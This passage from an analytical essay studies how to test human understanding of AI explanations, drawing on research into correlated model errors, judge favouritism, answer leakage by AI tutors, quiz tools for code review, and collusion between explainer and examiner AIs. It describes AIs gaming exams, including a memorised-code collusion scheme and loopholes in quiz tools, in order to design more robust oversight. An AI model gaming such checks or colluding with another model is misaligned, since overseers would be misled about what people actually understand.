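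A fresh context seems to do little about a model's blind spots. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) scored reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reports that were correct. Claude scored 28.6% in a fresh session and 27.1% in the session where it had written the work, a difference that could easily be chance. When the original session reviewed the work a second time, the score fell to 21.7%. Only the fresh session's advantage over this repeated review held up when Song reanalysed earlier results. A question setter still needs a fresh context so that the explanation doesn't steer its questions.

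Changing the prompt also had small effects. When Song withheld the original request from three reviewers made by other developers, their scores changed by −0.2, +2.2 and +3.0 percentage points. Song did not test whether these changes were more than noise.

Changing the model made a clearer difference. On average, two fresh Claude sessions both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found. The overlap was 46% for Claude and GPT-5.4, and 37% for Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model. Some of this drop may be because the models found different numbers of errors.

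*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared self-checking with checking by models from the same family and from other families. It measured how much more accurate the solutions accepted by the checker were than all the solver's solutions. If a solver is right 60% of the time and the accepted solutions are right 75% of the time, the checker has added 15 points. Models added the least when they checked their own solutions and the most when they checked solutions from other families. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's. The paper treats Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families although one company makes both, so its result supports changing the model series as well as the developer.

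Choosing a second model from a different company is a weak guarantee that it will make different errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice would give 33%, though unrelated models would agree more often than that because some wrong options are more plausible. After Kim and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement rate, and about 7 in a larger set of 349 models. One model from Google and another from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

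Training data is the hardest thing to vary. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested models from four developers on the features of 300 writing systems. It reports that the models deviated from the expected rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts, and attributes this to the web text they all learn from. This is plausible, but a direct test would need a comparable model trained on something else.

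People may be the most practical source of different "training data". In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, while the paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. These figures can't be used as *ρ* in the formula for missed flaws, because they compare the size and direction of errors. An unexpected event can make every forecast wrong in the same direction, even if the forecasters have little else in common.

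### How judges treat their relatives' students

*Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured a related problem in models that judge other models. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained copies of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged pairs of students by choosing the better answer to each test question.

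The score compares how two judges treat the same students. Suppose GPT-4o's student wins 60% of its contests with Gemini's student when GPT-4o is the judge, but 40% when Gemini is. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 20% above it. The same calculation for Gemini's student gives a second percentage, and the score is the mean of the two:

*score = ½ [(W_ii − A_i)/A_i + (W_jj − A_j)/A_j]*

*W_ii* is the win rate of model *i*'s student when *i* is the judge, and *A_i* is that student's average win rate under the two judges. A score of zero means that, on balance, the judges don't favour their own students. The calculation uses no outside standard of quality, so the score measures favouritism between judges and can't show how many of their verdicts were wrong.

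Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers. The last column shows each score as win rates in the simplest case, where the students are equally good and the judges equally biased.

| Relation to the judge | Average score | Student's win rate with its related judge / with the other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% | 62% / 38% |
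| Trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 19.3% | 60% / 40% |
| Trained on the judge's answers, different instructions | 22.3% | 61% / 39% |
| Same series | 8.9% | 54% / 46% |
| Different series of one family | 2.8% | 51% / 49% |

In the rows marked "trained on the judge's answers", a model that had learned from the judge wrote the training answers for a new model. The judge's preference was almost as strong after this extra step, and the score was more than twice that for a different model of the same series. A question setter from another company could therefore be more closely related to the explainer than it appears, if that company trained it on the explainer's output.

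The figures in the table come from one pair of students, so they may not hold for other models. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 judged each other's students, the same-model score was close to zero (−0.1% with one kind of student and 1.7% with the other). The 2.8% came from judges in a different series, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which were older and less capable as well as less closely related. They may have shown less favouritism because they were worse at detecting the features that the better judges rewarded.

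### Whether better models make more similar errors

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measured agreement beyond what accuracy would produce:

*κp = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)*

To get *c_obs*, they multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each answer option, add these products for each question, and average over the questions. The result is the chance that the models would choose the same option if each drew an answer from its own probabilities. The expected agreement *c_exp* is what two independent models would reach:

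*c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1)*

Here *a₁* and *a₂* are the average probabilities the models give to the right answer, and *m* is the number of options per question. Suppose two models each get 80% of four-option questions right. Independent models would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, of them. If these two agree on 75%, *κp* is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28.

For yes/no questions, if the models are equally accurate and each gives one answer, *κp* equals the *ρ* in the formula for missed flaws. With more options the two measures differ, because *κp* counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Two models that overlook a flaw for different reasons still both leave it out of the exam.

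Goel and colleagues used the measure to study nine judges, which marked free-text answers right or wrong from their own knowledge. Judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. These models also tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

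They then sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern among 71 models. When both models' accuracy was one standard deviation higher, their agreement on wrong answers was about 13 points higher, roughly six times the increase associated with sharing a developer.

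Two papers from 2026 partly support the trend. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* found that more capable models behaved more alike when they acted as traders in financial markets, but did not establish why. *CogGym*, which compares models' judgments with people's, found that Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to succeed and fail on the same experiments. Some of that similarity may come from certain experiments being hard for any model, and one pair of recent models can't show a trend.

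*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found mixed results when it compared the internal states of 14 models in three ways. More capable pairs were more alike on two of the measures but tended to be less alike on the third. Models with similar internal states may also make different mistakes.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, object that *κp* counts agreement on right answers, although a backup is needed only when something goes wrong. Their measure leaves out cases where both models are right and corrects for tempting wrong options. They looked for a way to predict which of 38 models would fail together, but did not test whether similarity grows with capability.

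The method compresses two models' ordinary writing together, and the combined file is smaller if the texts share patterns. After adjusting for how often each character occurs, the excess of shared wrong answers over chance on ten sets of test questions was 0.167 for the most similar fifth of model pairs and 0.086 for the least similar fifth. Comparing the texts by meaning did not help, since the excess was 0.141 in the most similar fifth and 0.139 in the least. An auditor could use compression to screen candidate models without access to their weights. But even the least similar pairs shared more wrong answers than chance would produce, so choosing a dissimilar model reduces shared errors but does not eliminate them.

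### From judging answers to setting questions

Most of this evidence concerns models that judge answers or take tests. Writing questions is a different task, so only some of the evidence applies to it.

If the setter works only from the plan and never reads the explanation, a judge's preference for familiar writing should matter little. Much of the favouritism that Li and colleagues found seems to come from style. When they had another model rewrite the answers in a neutral style, the favouritism score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%.

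False beliefs are more likely to carry over because the question setter usually drafts the answer key too. Wrong answer keys were the main source of self-bias in *SILENCER*, and the judges in Goel and colleagues' study also relied on their own knowledge.

Failure to notice a flaw carries over less directly from reviewing to setting questions, because a setter can ask about a flaw without recognising it, whereas Song's reviewers had to recognise each error. A setter that works through the plan section by section may ask how many years of rainfall records the engineers used simply because the plan gives the number. The examinee then has to know that the answer is ten, though she may still not realise that ten is too few.

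The risk can also be greater for a setter than for a reviewer. Song told the reviewers to look for errors, while a setter has to decide what is worth asking. Two related models might both know about the rainfall records and consider them a minor detail. None of these studies tested whether related models choose the same topics, so the 8.9% and 2.8% in *Preference Leakage* can't be used to estimate how many topics an exam will miss.

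A direct test would use old plans whose flaws were discovered later. The explainer would explain each plan, and several candidate setters would write questions without seeing the explanation. The organisers would then count the flaws that neither the explanation nor the questions covered. Real flaws would be better than planted ones. According to Song's logs, Claude planted the errors in that experiment, which may have made them easier or harder for Claude to find.

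### A less related but weaker model

The model least related to the first may be a poor question setter. Its independent errors are of little use if it doesn't understand the plan well enough to write questions about the difficult parts. A weak model might write questions about when construction starts and how tall the dam is, but none about how the engineers estimated the largest flood.

The formula for unequal miss rates shows how much weaker a setter can be if its errors are less correlated with the explainer's. Suppose the explainer and a closely related model each miss 10% of flaws, and their misses have a correlation of 0.5. Then 5.5% of flaws are missed by both. A less related setter, with a correlation of only 0.1, could miss about 40% of flaws before the share missed by both it and the explainer rose to 5.5%.

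This makes the weaker model look better than it is, because it counts only the flaws that the explainer failed to notice. An explainer may also notice a flaw and leave it out, particularly if mentioning it would make the subject harder to explain. In this example, the explainer notices 90 of every 100 flaws. The close relative would overlook four or five of those 90, and the weaker model about 34. If the main worry is that the explainer will leave out flaws it has noticed, the close relative is by far the better choice.

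Song's results also suggest that a second model from a different developer still has to be good at reviewing. Gemini 2.5 Flash came from a different developer than Claude, but its F1 score was 24.0%, lower than the 27.1% Claude scored when reviewing its own work in the same session. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3%, though its advantage over a fresh Claude session was not statistically significant. The best choice also depended on the material, with the fresh Claude session doing better on code (40.7% against 37.2%) and GPT-5.4 doing much better on documents (42.1% against 24.5%).

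Unfamiliarity can also cause false alarms. Song attributed 187 of the outside reviewers' 1,995 false alarms to the reviewer's own training. In 136 of these, the reviewer had said that a feature or tool specific to the model that wrote the work did not exist. A question setter with the same gap could list a real component as non-existent in the answer key, and a well-informed examinee would lose the mark.

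Stronger models tend to make more similar errors, so it is harder to find a second model that is both capable and different from the first. But Lu and colleagues found that stronger models were also better at checking the work of models from other families, and on those tasks their competence outweighed the similarity. This favours a setter from a different developer that is about as capable as the explainer over a weak model chosen only for being different.

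Using two setters can help when the budget allows it. In Song's experiment, two fresh Claude reviews together found 64 of the 150 errors, while one Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review found 85. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so some of the gain may come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. For a document such as the dam plan, it would be sensible for the other developer's model to write most of the questions and a fresh copy of the explainer to add some on the technical details, with no reward for either.

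The choice also needs to be checked again when either model changes. Song, Cai and Zhao (2026), in *When AI Reviews Its Own Code*, repeatedly retrained code models on their own output. When a model selected which of its own programs to keep, its approval scores rose while its results on programming tests fell. Fixed checks, such as whether the code compiled, did not become more lenient, but they didn't stop the decline. A question setter could similarly lose its independence if its developer retrains it on the explainer's output, even if it keeps the same name and still passes the same documentation checks.

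## Keeping the questions and answers out of the explanation

Even when the question setter is well chosen, the explainer may be able to prepare for the exam. It may have read the questions, or learned from past exams what this setter tends to ask. Both are *question leakage*, in which the questions, or a good guess at them, shape the explanation. *Answer leakage* occurs when the explanation contains an answer that the examinee can repeat without understanding it. This can happen even if the explainer didn't anticipate the question.

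### How the exam gets into the explanation

In the simplest kind of leak, the explainer reads the exam questions itself. Suppose the planners keep the questions in the same shared folder as the engineering reports, and the explainer reads the whole folder before it talks to anyone. If it finds five questions there, it can teach those five answers and skip the rest of the plan. Restricting access prevents this, and the planners can check that the restriction worked by logging which files the explainer opens.

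Predicting the questions is harder to stop because it breaks no rule. If the setter has asked for the project's height, cost and start date in each of the last thirty exams, an explainer trained on the results will learn to state those three facts early and repeat them. It doesn't need a record of the old questions, since training reinforces explanations that happened to match them. Fixed templates like those in Balepur and colleagues' programming experiment make the questions easier to predict, and so does a model's tendency to ask about dates and figures.

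An explainer that doesn't know the exam questions can still leak answers, because many sensible questions about a plan ask for its main conclusions, and any decent summary will contain them. For example, the explainer might say that the wall will withstand a one-in-200-year flood. The examinee can repeat this without knowing what such a flood is, or that the engineers estimated it from only ten years of rainfall records.

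### Where teaching becomes coaching

An explanation isn't bad just because it answers an exam question. If the reservoir will flood a village, the explainer should say so and the exam should ask about it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, estimated that human explanations also gave away the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions, and about 97% of the time for questions on whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers don't take this as a sign that the explanations are bad.

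Teaching becomes coaching when the explainer chooses material because it is likely to be on the exam, rather than because it matters to the listener. The difference would show if someone else wrote the questions. A resident who had learned about the village would still know something useful, but ten minutes spent on the start date would no longer help her.

*EduFair-Bench* (2026), a test of AI tutors, has a workable rule for deciding when a tutor has leaked an answer. A tutor leaks if it states part of the final answer, or a key intermediate result, that the student was supposed to work out. Asking a question, hinting at a direction or confirming what the student has already produced doesn't count as a leak.

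This suits arithmetic, where the student can work out everything. A resident of the valley can't work out the level of the reservoir, so the explainer has to tell her that it will be 212 metres above sea level. She could then conclude that her house, at 205 metres, will flood, but it would be perverse for the explainer to withhold that just to save it for the exam. It can tell her, and the exam can ask whether a school at 209 metres, which the explanation never mentioned, will stay dry.

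### How much foreseen questions raise a score

Suppose the explainer foresees a share *q* of the questions and the examinee learns those answers by rote. On the rest she relies on her true competence *p*, the share she would get right if nobody had prepared her for particular questions. Her expected score is

*s = q + (1 − q)p*

If *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.4, her score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70%, assuming she remembers all the rote answers. If she remembers only 90% of them, her score falls to 65%.

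If an examinee has perfect recall, her score exceeds her competence by *q*(1 − *p*), so the examinees who understand least gain most. When the explainer has foreseen half the questions, someone with a competence of 40% gains 30 points and someone at 80% gains 10. They score 70% and 90%, so both pass if the pass mark is 70%.

Under the formula, one more point of *q* adds 1 − *p* points to the score, and one more point of *p* adds 1 − *q*. In the example, these are 0.6 and 0.5. If a point of each takes the same effort, foreseeing questions raises the score more than teaching does whenever *q* is greater than *p*. Teaching also adds less to the score as the explainer foresees more questions. Unpredictable questions therefore make the score more accurate and give the explainer a stronger reason to teach.

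### Comparing predictable questions with fresh ones

An auditor doesn't know *q* but can look for signs of it. The auditor gives another model the explanation, without the exam, and asks it to list fifty questions an examiner might ask. Exam questions that match the list count as predictable, and the others as fresh. If the examinee got all ten predictable questions right but only four of ten fresh ones, her 70% score probably overstates what she understands.

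A fresh copy of the explainer would be a good choice for this job because the auditor wants to know what the explainer could have guessed. It would be a poor choice for writing the questions, since it shares the explainer's blind spots.

The gap doesn't prove coaching, because an honest explainer also spends most of its time on the most important facts, which make the most predictable questions. Predictable questions may also be easier to answer. A control group that hasn't heard the explanation should therefore take the same exam. If this group scores 50% on the predictable questions and 35% on the fresh ones, the explanation has added 50 points on the predictable questions and only 5 on the fresh ones.

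Pairing each predictable question with a fresh one on the same topic also helps. If the predictable question asks at what level the spillway opens in the wet season, the fresh one can be whether the spillway would be open on a given date at a given water level. An examinee who can answer only the first question knows the level but not how to use it.

With only ten questions of each kind, one person's two scores could easily differ by 20 points by chance, so the comparison needs many examinees. The auditor can also compare explainers. Suppose a model can predict 60% of the exam from this explainer's explanations, but only 30% from those of an explainer that never trained on this setter's exams. The difference suggests that the first explainer has learned the setter's habits.

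### Leakage-adjusted simulatability

Hase and colleagues built a similar comparison into a single score for *simulatability*, which is how well an observer can predict a model's output. One model answered a question and explained its answer. Another model, the simulator, tried to predict that answer from the question and explanation together, from the question alone, and from the explanation alone.

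For each item, let *c* be 1 if the simulator predicts the answer correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The gain from the explanation is

*gain = c(question, explanation) − c(question)*

The indicator for leakage is *c*(explanation). If the simulator can predict the answer from the explanation without seeing the question, the item counts as leaking. The leakage-adjusted score is the plain average of the mean gains in the leaking and non-leaking groups:

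*LAS = ½ (G_leaking + G_non-leaking)*

Suppose that 80 of 100 items leak, and that the explanation raises accuracy by 40 points on these and by 5 points on the other 20. The raw gain is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 5, or 33 points. The adjusted gain is (40 + 5)/2, or 22.5 points. Each group counts for half of the adjusted gain, however many items it contains. An auditor should still report the gain for each group, because gains of 22.5 points in both groups would produce the same average and be much less worrying.

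The adjustment made a large difference for one model that Hase and colleagues tested. Given the model's explanations, the simulator predicted 93.7% of its answers about sentence pairs, but the adjusted gain was −15.8 points. The explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the simulator.

Hase and colleagues also asked crowd workers to rate explanations, and the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer. This is another reason not to reward an explainer for high ratings.

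When the method is used on an exam for people, the control group can supply the question-only scores. The explanation-only test needs a substitute, since nobody can answer an exam question without seeing it. One option would be a simple program that finds the sentence in the explanation that is most similar to the question and copies the answer from it. Any question the program gets right would count as leaking.

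### Weaknesses of the adjusted score and later methods

The score depends on sorting the items correctly. Three authors took the simulator's place for 600 items and judged that the answer had leaked in 87 of the 214 items that the model had classed as non-leaking. The supposedly non-leaking group may therefore contain many items that leak.

Equal weighting becomes a problem when nearly all items leak. If 97 of 100 items leak, the other three determine half the score, and changing one prediction among them moves it by about 17 points. Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, note that frequent leakage can overwhelm the averaging. They also tested the score on deliberately poor explanations. When a generator saw only the answer, and not the material it was explaining, its explanations scored 0.068. When it had complete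 information, they scored 0.047. The difference is small, but a sound measure should have scored the explanations based on complete information clearly higher.

A successor, *RORA* (2024), tries to discount the leaked words. It detects words that may give away the answer, creates edited training examples, and trains an evaluator not to rely on those words. The paper reports that this measure is more robust than earlier ones, which were highly sensitive to explanations that merely restated or paraphrased the answer.

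More capable simulators create another problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) presents evidence that language models can rely on what they already know about the task instead of the explanation. Disguising the names of the possible answers doesn't fully solve this, because an uninformative explanation that leaks the label can still score well.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, took a simpler approach and tested each explanation on questions other than the one it explained. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a listener should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The researchers compared such expectations with the model's actual answers. On questions with two possible answers, the expectations matched GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's answers only about 80% of the time. How plausible people found an explanation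 didn't correlate with how well it let them predict the model.

In an exam on the dam, the equivalent question would be what happens if the wet season starts a month early. Chen and colleagues had models write the new questions from the explanation, but an exam setter should write them from the plan.

Later work combines altered questions with a comparison group. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had both people and AI judges predict a model's answers with and without its explanations. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) used an AI judge in the same way and found that rewriting an explanation to be more fluent did not necessarily make it more useful for prediction.

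### Rewarding a tutor for its student's success

Hase and colleagues also tried to remove leakage through training. They rewarded explanations that helped the simulator and penalised those that let it predict the answer without the question. In one case leakage fell from 86% to 75%, but the adjusted score changed significantly in only one of four tests.

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, trained a tutor much as Armstrong's proposal would train an explainer. The tutor was Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and the student was another model, Llama-3.1-8B. They discussed a mathematics problem that the student usually got wrong on its own. The student then attempted the problem several times, and the tutor's reward increased with how often the student got it right.

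AI judges also read each conversation to check whether the tutor had been helpful and whether it had given away the solution. If any judge rejected the conversation, the tutor lost a penalty *λ*:

*reward = s − λ(1 − a)*

Here *s* is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and *a* is 1 if every judge accepted the conversation and 0 otherwise. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained tutors with different penalties and tested them on 500 new problems. A judge that was not used in training and came from a different model family decided whether the tutor had leaked the solution.

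| Tutor | Gain in student's success rate (points) | Conversations with a leaked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Without a penalty, training tripled both the student's gain and the rate of leakage. A penalty of 0.75 cut leakage to about a tenth of conversations but lowered the gain by 11 points. The figures don't change steadily between 0.75 and 1.25, which may reflect chance differences between training runs, so the table is better evidence for the general trade-off than for any one setting.

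Under this formula, a small penalty may not be enough to discourage leaking. Suppose that leaking the solution guarantees success, that the judges catch a share *d* of leaks, and that they never reject a conversation for any other reason. The average reward is then 1 − *dλ* for leaking and the success rate for teaching without leaks. With a penalty of 0.75 and judges that catch 80% of leaks, the tutor gets a higher average reward by leaking whenever teaching without leaks would succeed less than 40% of the time. With a penalty of 1.5, leaking never gives a higher average reward as long as the judges catch at least two leaks in three.

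The 11-point drop may not mean the student learned less. The test used the same problem the tutor and student had discussed, so a student that copied the solution from the conversation would have got it right. Tutors with a low penalty also sometimes leaked the answer less obviously, by reducing the problem to a fragment such as "2+3=?" and leaving the student to finish it.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of whether the student can transfer what it learned. They used only one student model and no human students. A test on a fresh problem of the same type would have made a leaked solution much less useful, even without a penalty.

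A tutor can have a low leakage rate without helping the student much, since a tutor that says nothing never leaks the solution. In the same tests, Google's specialised tutoring model LearnLM 2.0 Flash leaked the solution in 0.9% of conversations but raised the student's success rate by only 4.3 points.

Telling an AI tutor not to reveal the answer works only partly. In *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks*, Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) gave tutors the solutions to school mathematics problems, with instructions not to reveal them. Qwen2.5-32B leaked the answer in 4% of conversations with a simulated student that mostly cooperated, Llama-3.1-8B in 10%, Qwen2.5-7B in 14%, and a tutor from Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' work in 17%.

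These results are only a rough guide to what would happen with ordinary students. The researchers told the simulated student to seek the answer, but in well over half of the conversations it solved the problem itself, which ended the conversation and left the tutor fewer chances to reveal the answer. Zhao and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which a tutor based on ChatGPT revealed the solution in 66% of interactions.

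Someone who explains a dam doesn't need to know the exam questions, so the organisers can withhold them instead of relying on an instruction to keep them out of the explanation. They can't do this with a mathematics tutor, which has to know which problem its student is working on.

### Quizzes that block a code change

Some software teams already test people's understanding of AI-written work. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly practitioner articles, on how developers lose track of what their code does. Code can work and pass its tests for months before anyone discovers, often because something has broken, that nobody on the team understands it.

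As one remedy, practitioners propose a *comprehension gate*, which requires developers to show that they understand AI-generated code before accepting it. Some want the developer to explain how the code can fail and why it takes its approach. Others configure the coding agent to quiz the developer and block the change until the developer can explain it. The review collects practitioners' accounts and doesn't measure whether these gates improve understanding.

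Two tools turn the idea into an exam for pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Both can stop a team from merging a change (adding it to that code) until someone passes.

*PR Quiz*, by the developer dkamm, tests the reviewer. When the reviewer approves a change, a model writes multiple-choice questions about it. By default, the reviewer has ten minutes and three attempts, and the tool skips changes of fewer than 100 lines. A team can allow unlimited attempts.

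The reviewer gets the questions after the review, so they can't study only what the quiz will cover. But if later attempts repeat the questions, *q* rises to 1 and the score no longer depends on competence. Ten minutes is also long enough to consult the AI that wrote the code. And a short change can matter a lot, for example if a single line sets the water level at which the spillway opens.

IslandBytes's *I built a merge gate that quizzes developers on their own code* describes Commit Comprehension Gate, which tests the developer who submitted the change. Claude writes three multiple-choice questions from the changed lines, and the developer has to get all three right. They can retry as often as they like, and the questions stay the same until they submit new code. If each question has four options, there are only 64 possible sets of answers, so a developer could pass by trying them all.

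The tool also stores the answer key in a hidden part of the comment that displays the questions, so the examinee could find it. The tool checks that the answers come from the right person's account, but not how that person arrived at them.

IslandBytes had practical reasons for this design, which needs no database and calls Claude only once for each version of the code. The gaps matter little for developers who want to check their own understanding, but they would matter much more if an AI earned reward for each pass or an auditor relied on the results.

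Closing some of these gaps would be cheap, since quizzing a developer on a typical pull request costs 5 to 10 cents. The tool could generate 30 questions at once, draw three for each attempt, and keep the answer key on a server that the developer can't read. A second attempt would then repeat an average of 0.3 questions from the first. The developer could still ask a coding assistant for the answers, because the assistant is available during the quiz.

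### The order of events

The examiner can prevent much of this by following the order of Armstrong's exam. The explainer first finishes its explanation, including any conversation with the examinee. The examiner then draws the questions, and the explainer stays silent until the examinee hands in her answers. The examiner should also store a copy of the explanation before the draw.

Storing the explanation before drawing the questions gives the explainer a strong reason to teach, provided the pool is as large as Armstrong wanted. Interactive proofs use hidden random challenges for a similar purpose. The auditor can use the stored copy to check whether anyone revised the explanation after the draw, and to sort the questions into predictable and fresh ones.

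If the examinee will have the written explanation when she makes the real decision, she can reasonably keep it during the exam. A question whose answer appears in the text will then test only whether she can find it, so most questions should require her to apply what she has read to new cases.

This order protects a single exam, but training the explainer on exam rewards can still teach it what the setter tends to ask. The examiner should retire used questions, vary the templates, and keep a separate exam by a different setter that never affects the reward. If scores on the rewarded exams rise from 60% to 80% while scores on the separate exam stay at 60%, the explainer has probably learned to predict the setter's questions.

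## Preventing the explainer and the examiner from cooperating

*Collusion* occurs when the explainer and the setter act together so that the examinee passes without understanding. It differs from an explainer learning on its own to predict the exam. Suppose the dam plan has 20 topics, and the explainer teaches only five. If the setter earns reward when the examinee passes, it may learn to ask about the same five, and the examinee will score 100%. On yes/no questions about topics drawn at random, she would know a quarter of the answers and guess the rest, scoring 62.5% on average.

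A blind spot that both models share, such as overlooking the short rainfall record, can look like cooperation from outside, even though neither model has adapted to the other.

In his earlier post, *Humans as a truth channel*, Armstrong rewarded both AIs for a right answer to give the translator an incentive to word the question clearly. But training will strengthen any pair of habits that produces more right answers, whether or not the person understands more, so the two models can come to collude without intending or recognizing it.

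### The memorised code

A commenter on *True understanding comes from passing exams* suggested how two AIs might exploit this. The explainer would compress its advice into a short string and have the person memorise it with a memory palace, which involves imagining objects placed around a familiar building. The translator would then extract the string and use it to answer the questions.

Armstrong replied that the translator gets no information from the person and doesn't answer anything, so it would have to tell a stranger how to use the string. He doubted this would work in most situations, but was wary that something like it might.

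The commenter saw no obstacle, since the translator could turn a technical question about proteins into "is the third object in the memory palace a warm color". For the dam, the third object might stand for the wells in the lower valley. After reading the groundwater survey, the explainer tells the person to imagine a red lamp there. The translator knows that the third object stands for the wells, but not what color it is. The person correctly answers "yes" without ever having heard about the wells. Keeping the translator ignorant of the answer doesn't prevent this, because the explainer has already given the person the answer in code, and the translator only needs to know the code.

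Armstrong conceded that the scheme could work if a person were able and willing to do better with a memory palace than with true understanding. He thought it was brittle, because both AIs have to know the exact sequence, and he suggested breaking it by making them less certain of each other. He wrote that the "big unknown" was whether memorised data would beat something like genuine understanding with a billion or more questions.

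A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post raised a similar objection that involves only one AI. The AI could reword all the questions before it saw the evidence, then give the person a compressed table of answers to the reworded questions. Armstrong replied that the table "has to run on a human mind", and that understanding helps people run such things. This is a good reply if the person has to decompress the table, since hardly anyone could do that in their head. It is weaker if the translator does the hard part and the person only has to remember something simple, such as the colour of a lamp.

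### How brittle the code is

Some made-up scores show what Armstrong meant by "brittle". Each score is the share of questions the person answers correctly, and both models receive it as their reward.

| | Translator asks plainly | Translator words questions for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer teaches the subject | 70% | 50% |
| Explainer teaches the code | 50% | 95% |

Both models would earn more if they used the code, but neither can gain by switching to it alone. If the translator uses the code's wording in a share *x* of exams, the explainer earns more from the code only when

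*0.95x + 0.5(1 − x) > 0.5x + 0.7(1 − x)*

This holds when *x* is above about 31%. Two models that start with honest habits might therefore never find the code. But they could still reach it gradually, if the explainer mostly teaches and adds a few memory aids that happen to suit the translator's wording. The table omits such mixtures, so it probably makes the honest arrangement look more stable than it is.

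### How much a memorised code can hold

Nobody in the discussion put a number on Armstrong's unknown, but information theory supplies one for a simple case. Suppose the pool has *N* yes/no questions whose answers are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A question and its negation count as one. To answer with an average accuracy of *a* (at least 50%), a person relying on a memorised code needs at least *b* bits, where

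*b ≥ N(1 − H(a))*

*H(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)*

The binary entropy, *H*(*a*), is the uncertainty that remains about each answer. It is 1 bit when accuracy is 50%, so guessing requires no memory. It is 0 when accuracy is 100%, so a perfect score requires one bit of memory per question.

For 1,000 questions and an accuracy of 90%, *H*(*a*) is about 0.469, and the person needs at least 531 bits. If she memorised a list of answers and guessed the rest, she would have to memorise 800 answers to reach the same accuracy. An efficient code is shorter than a list, but still far too long for most people to learn in one conversation.

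With 100 bits and a million questions, accuracy can't exceed about 50.6%. The order of a shuffled pack of cards contains about 226 bits, so someone who could memorise a pack would be limited to 50.9%. An accuracy of 60% would take about 29,000 bits, which is equivalent to memorising 129 packs.

These figures favour Armstrong, but real questions are not independent. Suppose the pool contains a million questions about whether particular places in the valley will be under water. Nearly all the answers depend on one number, the level of the reservoir. Recording the level as a whole number of metres from 0 to 255 takes 8 bits. Someone who knows the level will be 212 metres can answer almost every question, given the height of each place.

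A short code can therefore work well in the same cases as a simple explanation. For a school at 209 metres, the translator could ask, "Is your number greater than 209?" A person who has memorised 212 will correctly say "yes", even if she doesn't know that 212 is a water level. Asking more questions of this kind, however many, won't reveal whether she knows what the number means.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham judge understanding by performance alone, so by their standard the person and the translator together might count as understanding the subject. But the person won't have the translator with her when she has to decide whether to move house. If someone asks her whether the school will flood, she won't know that the number is relevant. The wording of the questions matters more here than the size of the pool.

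### What multi-prover proofs assume

Computer scientists have long studied how to question two parties who may have prepared a story together. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs* (Ben-Or, Goldwasser and colleagues, 1988) describes two *provers* who try to convince a *verifier* that a claim is true. The provers may be lying and have unlimited computing power, while the verifier's is limited. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand and even share a long string of random numbers, but once the questioning starts, they may not exchange messages or see what the verifier says to the other.

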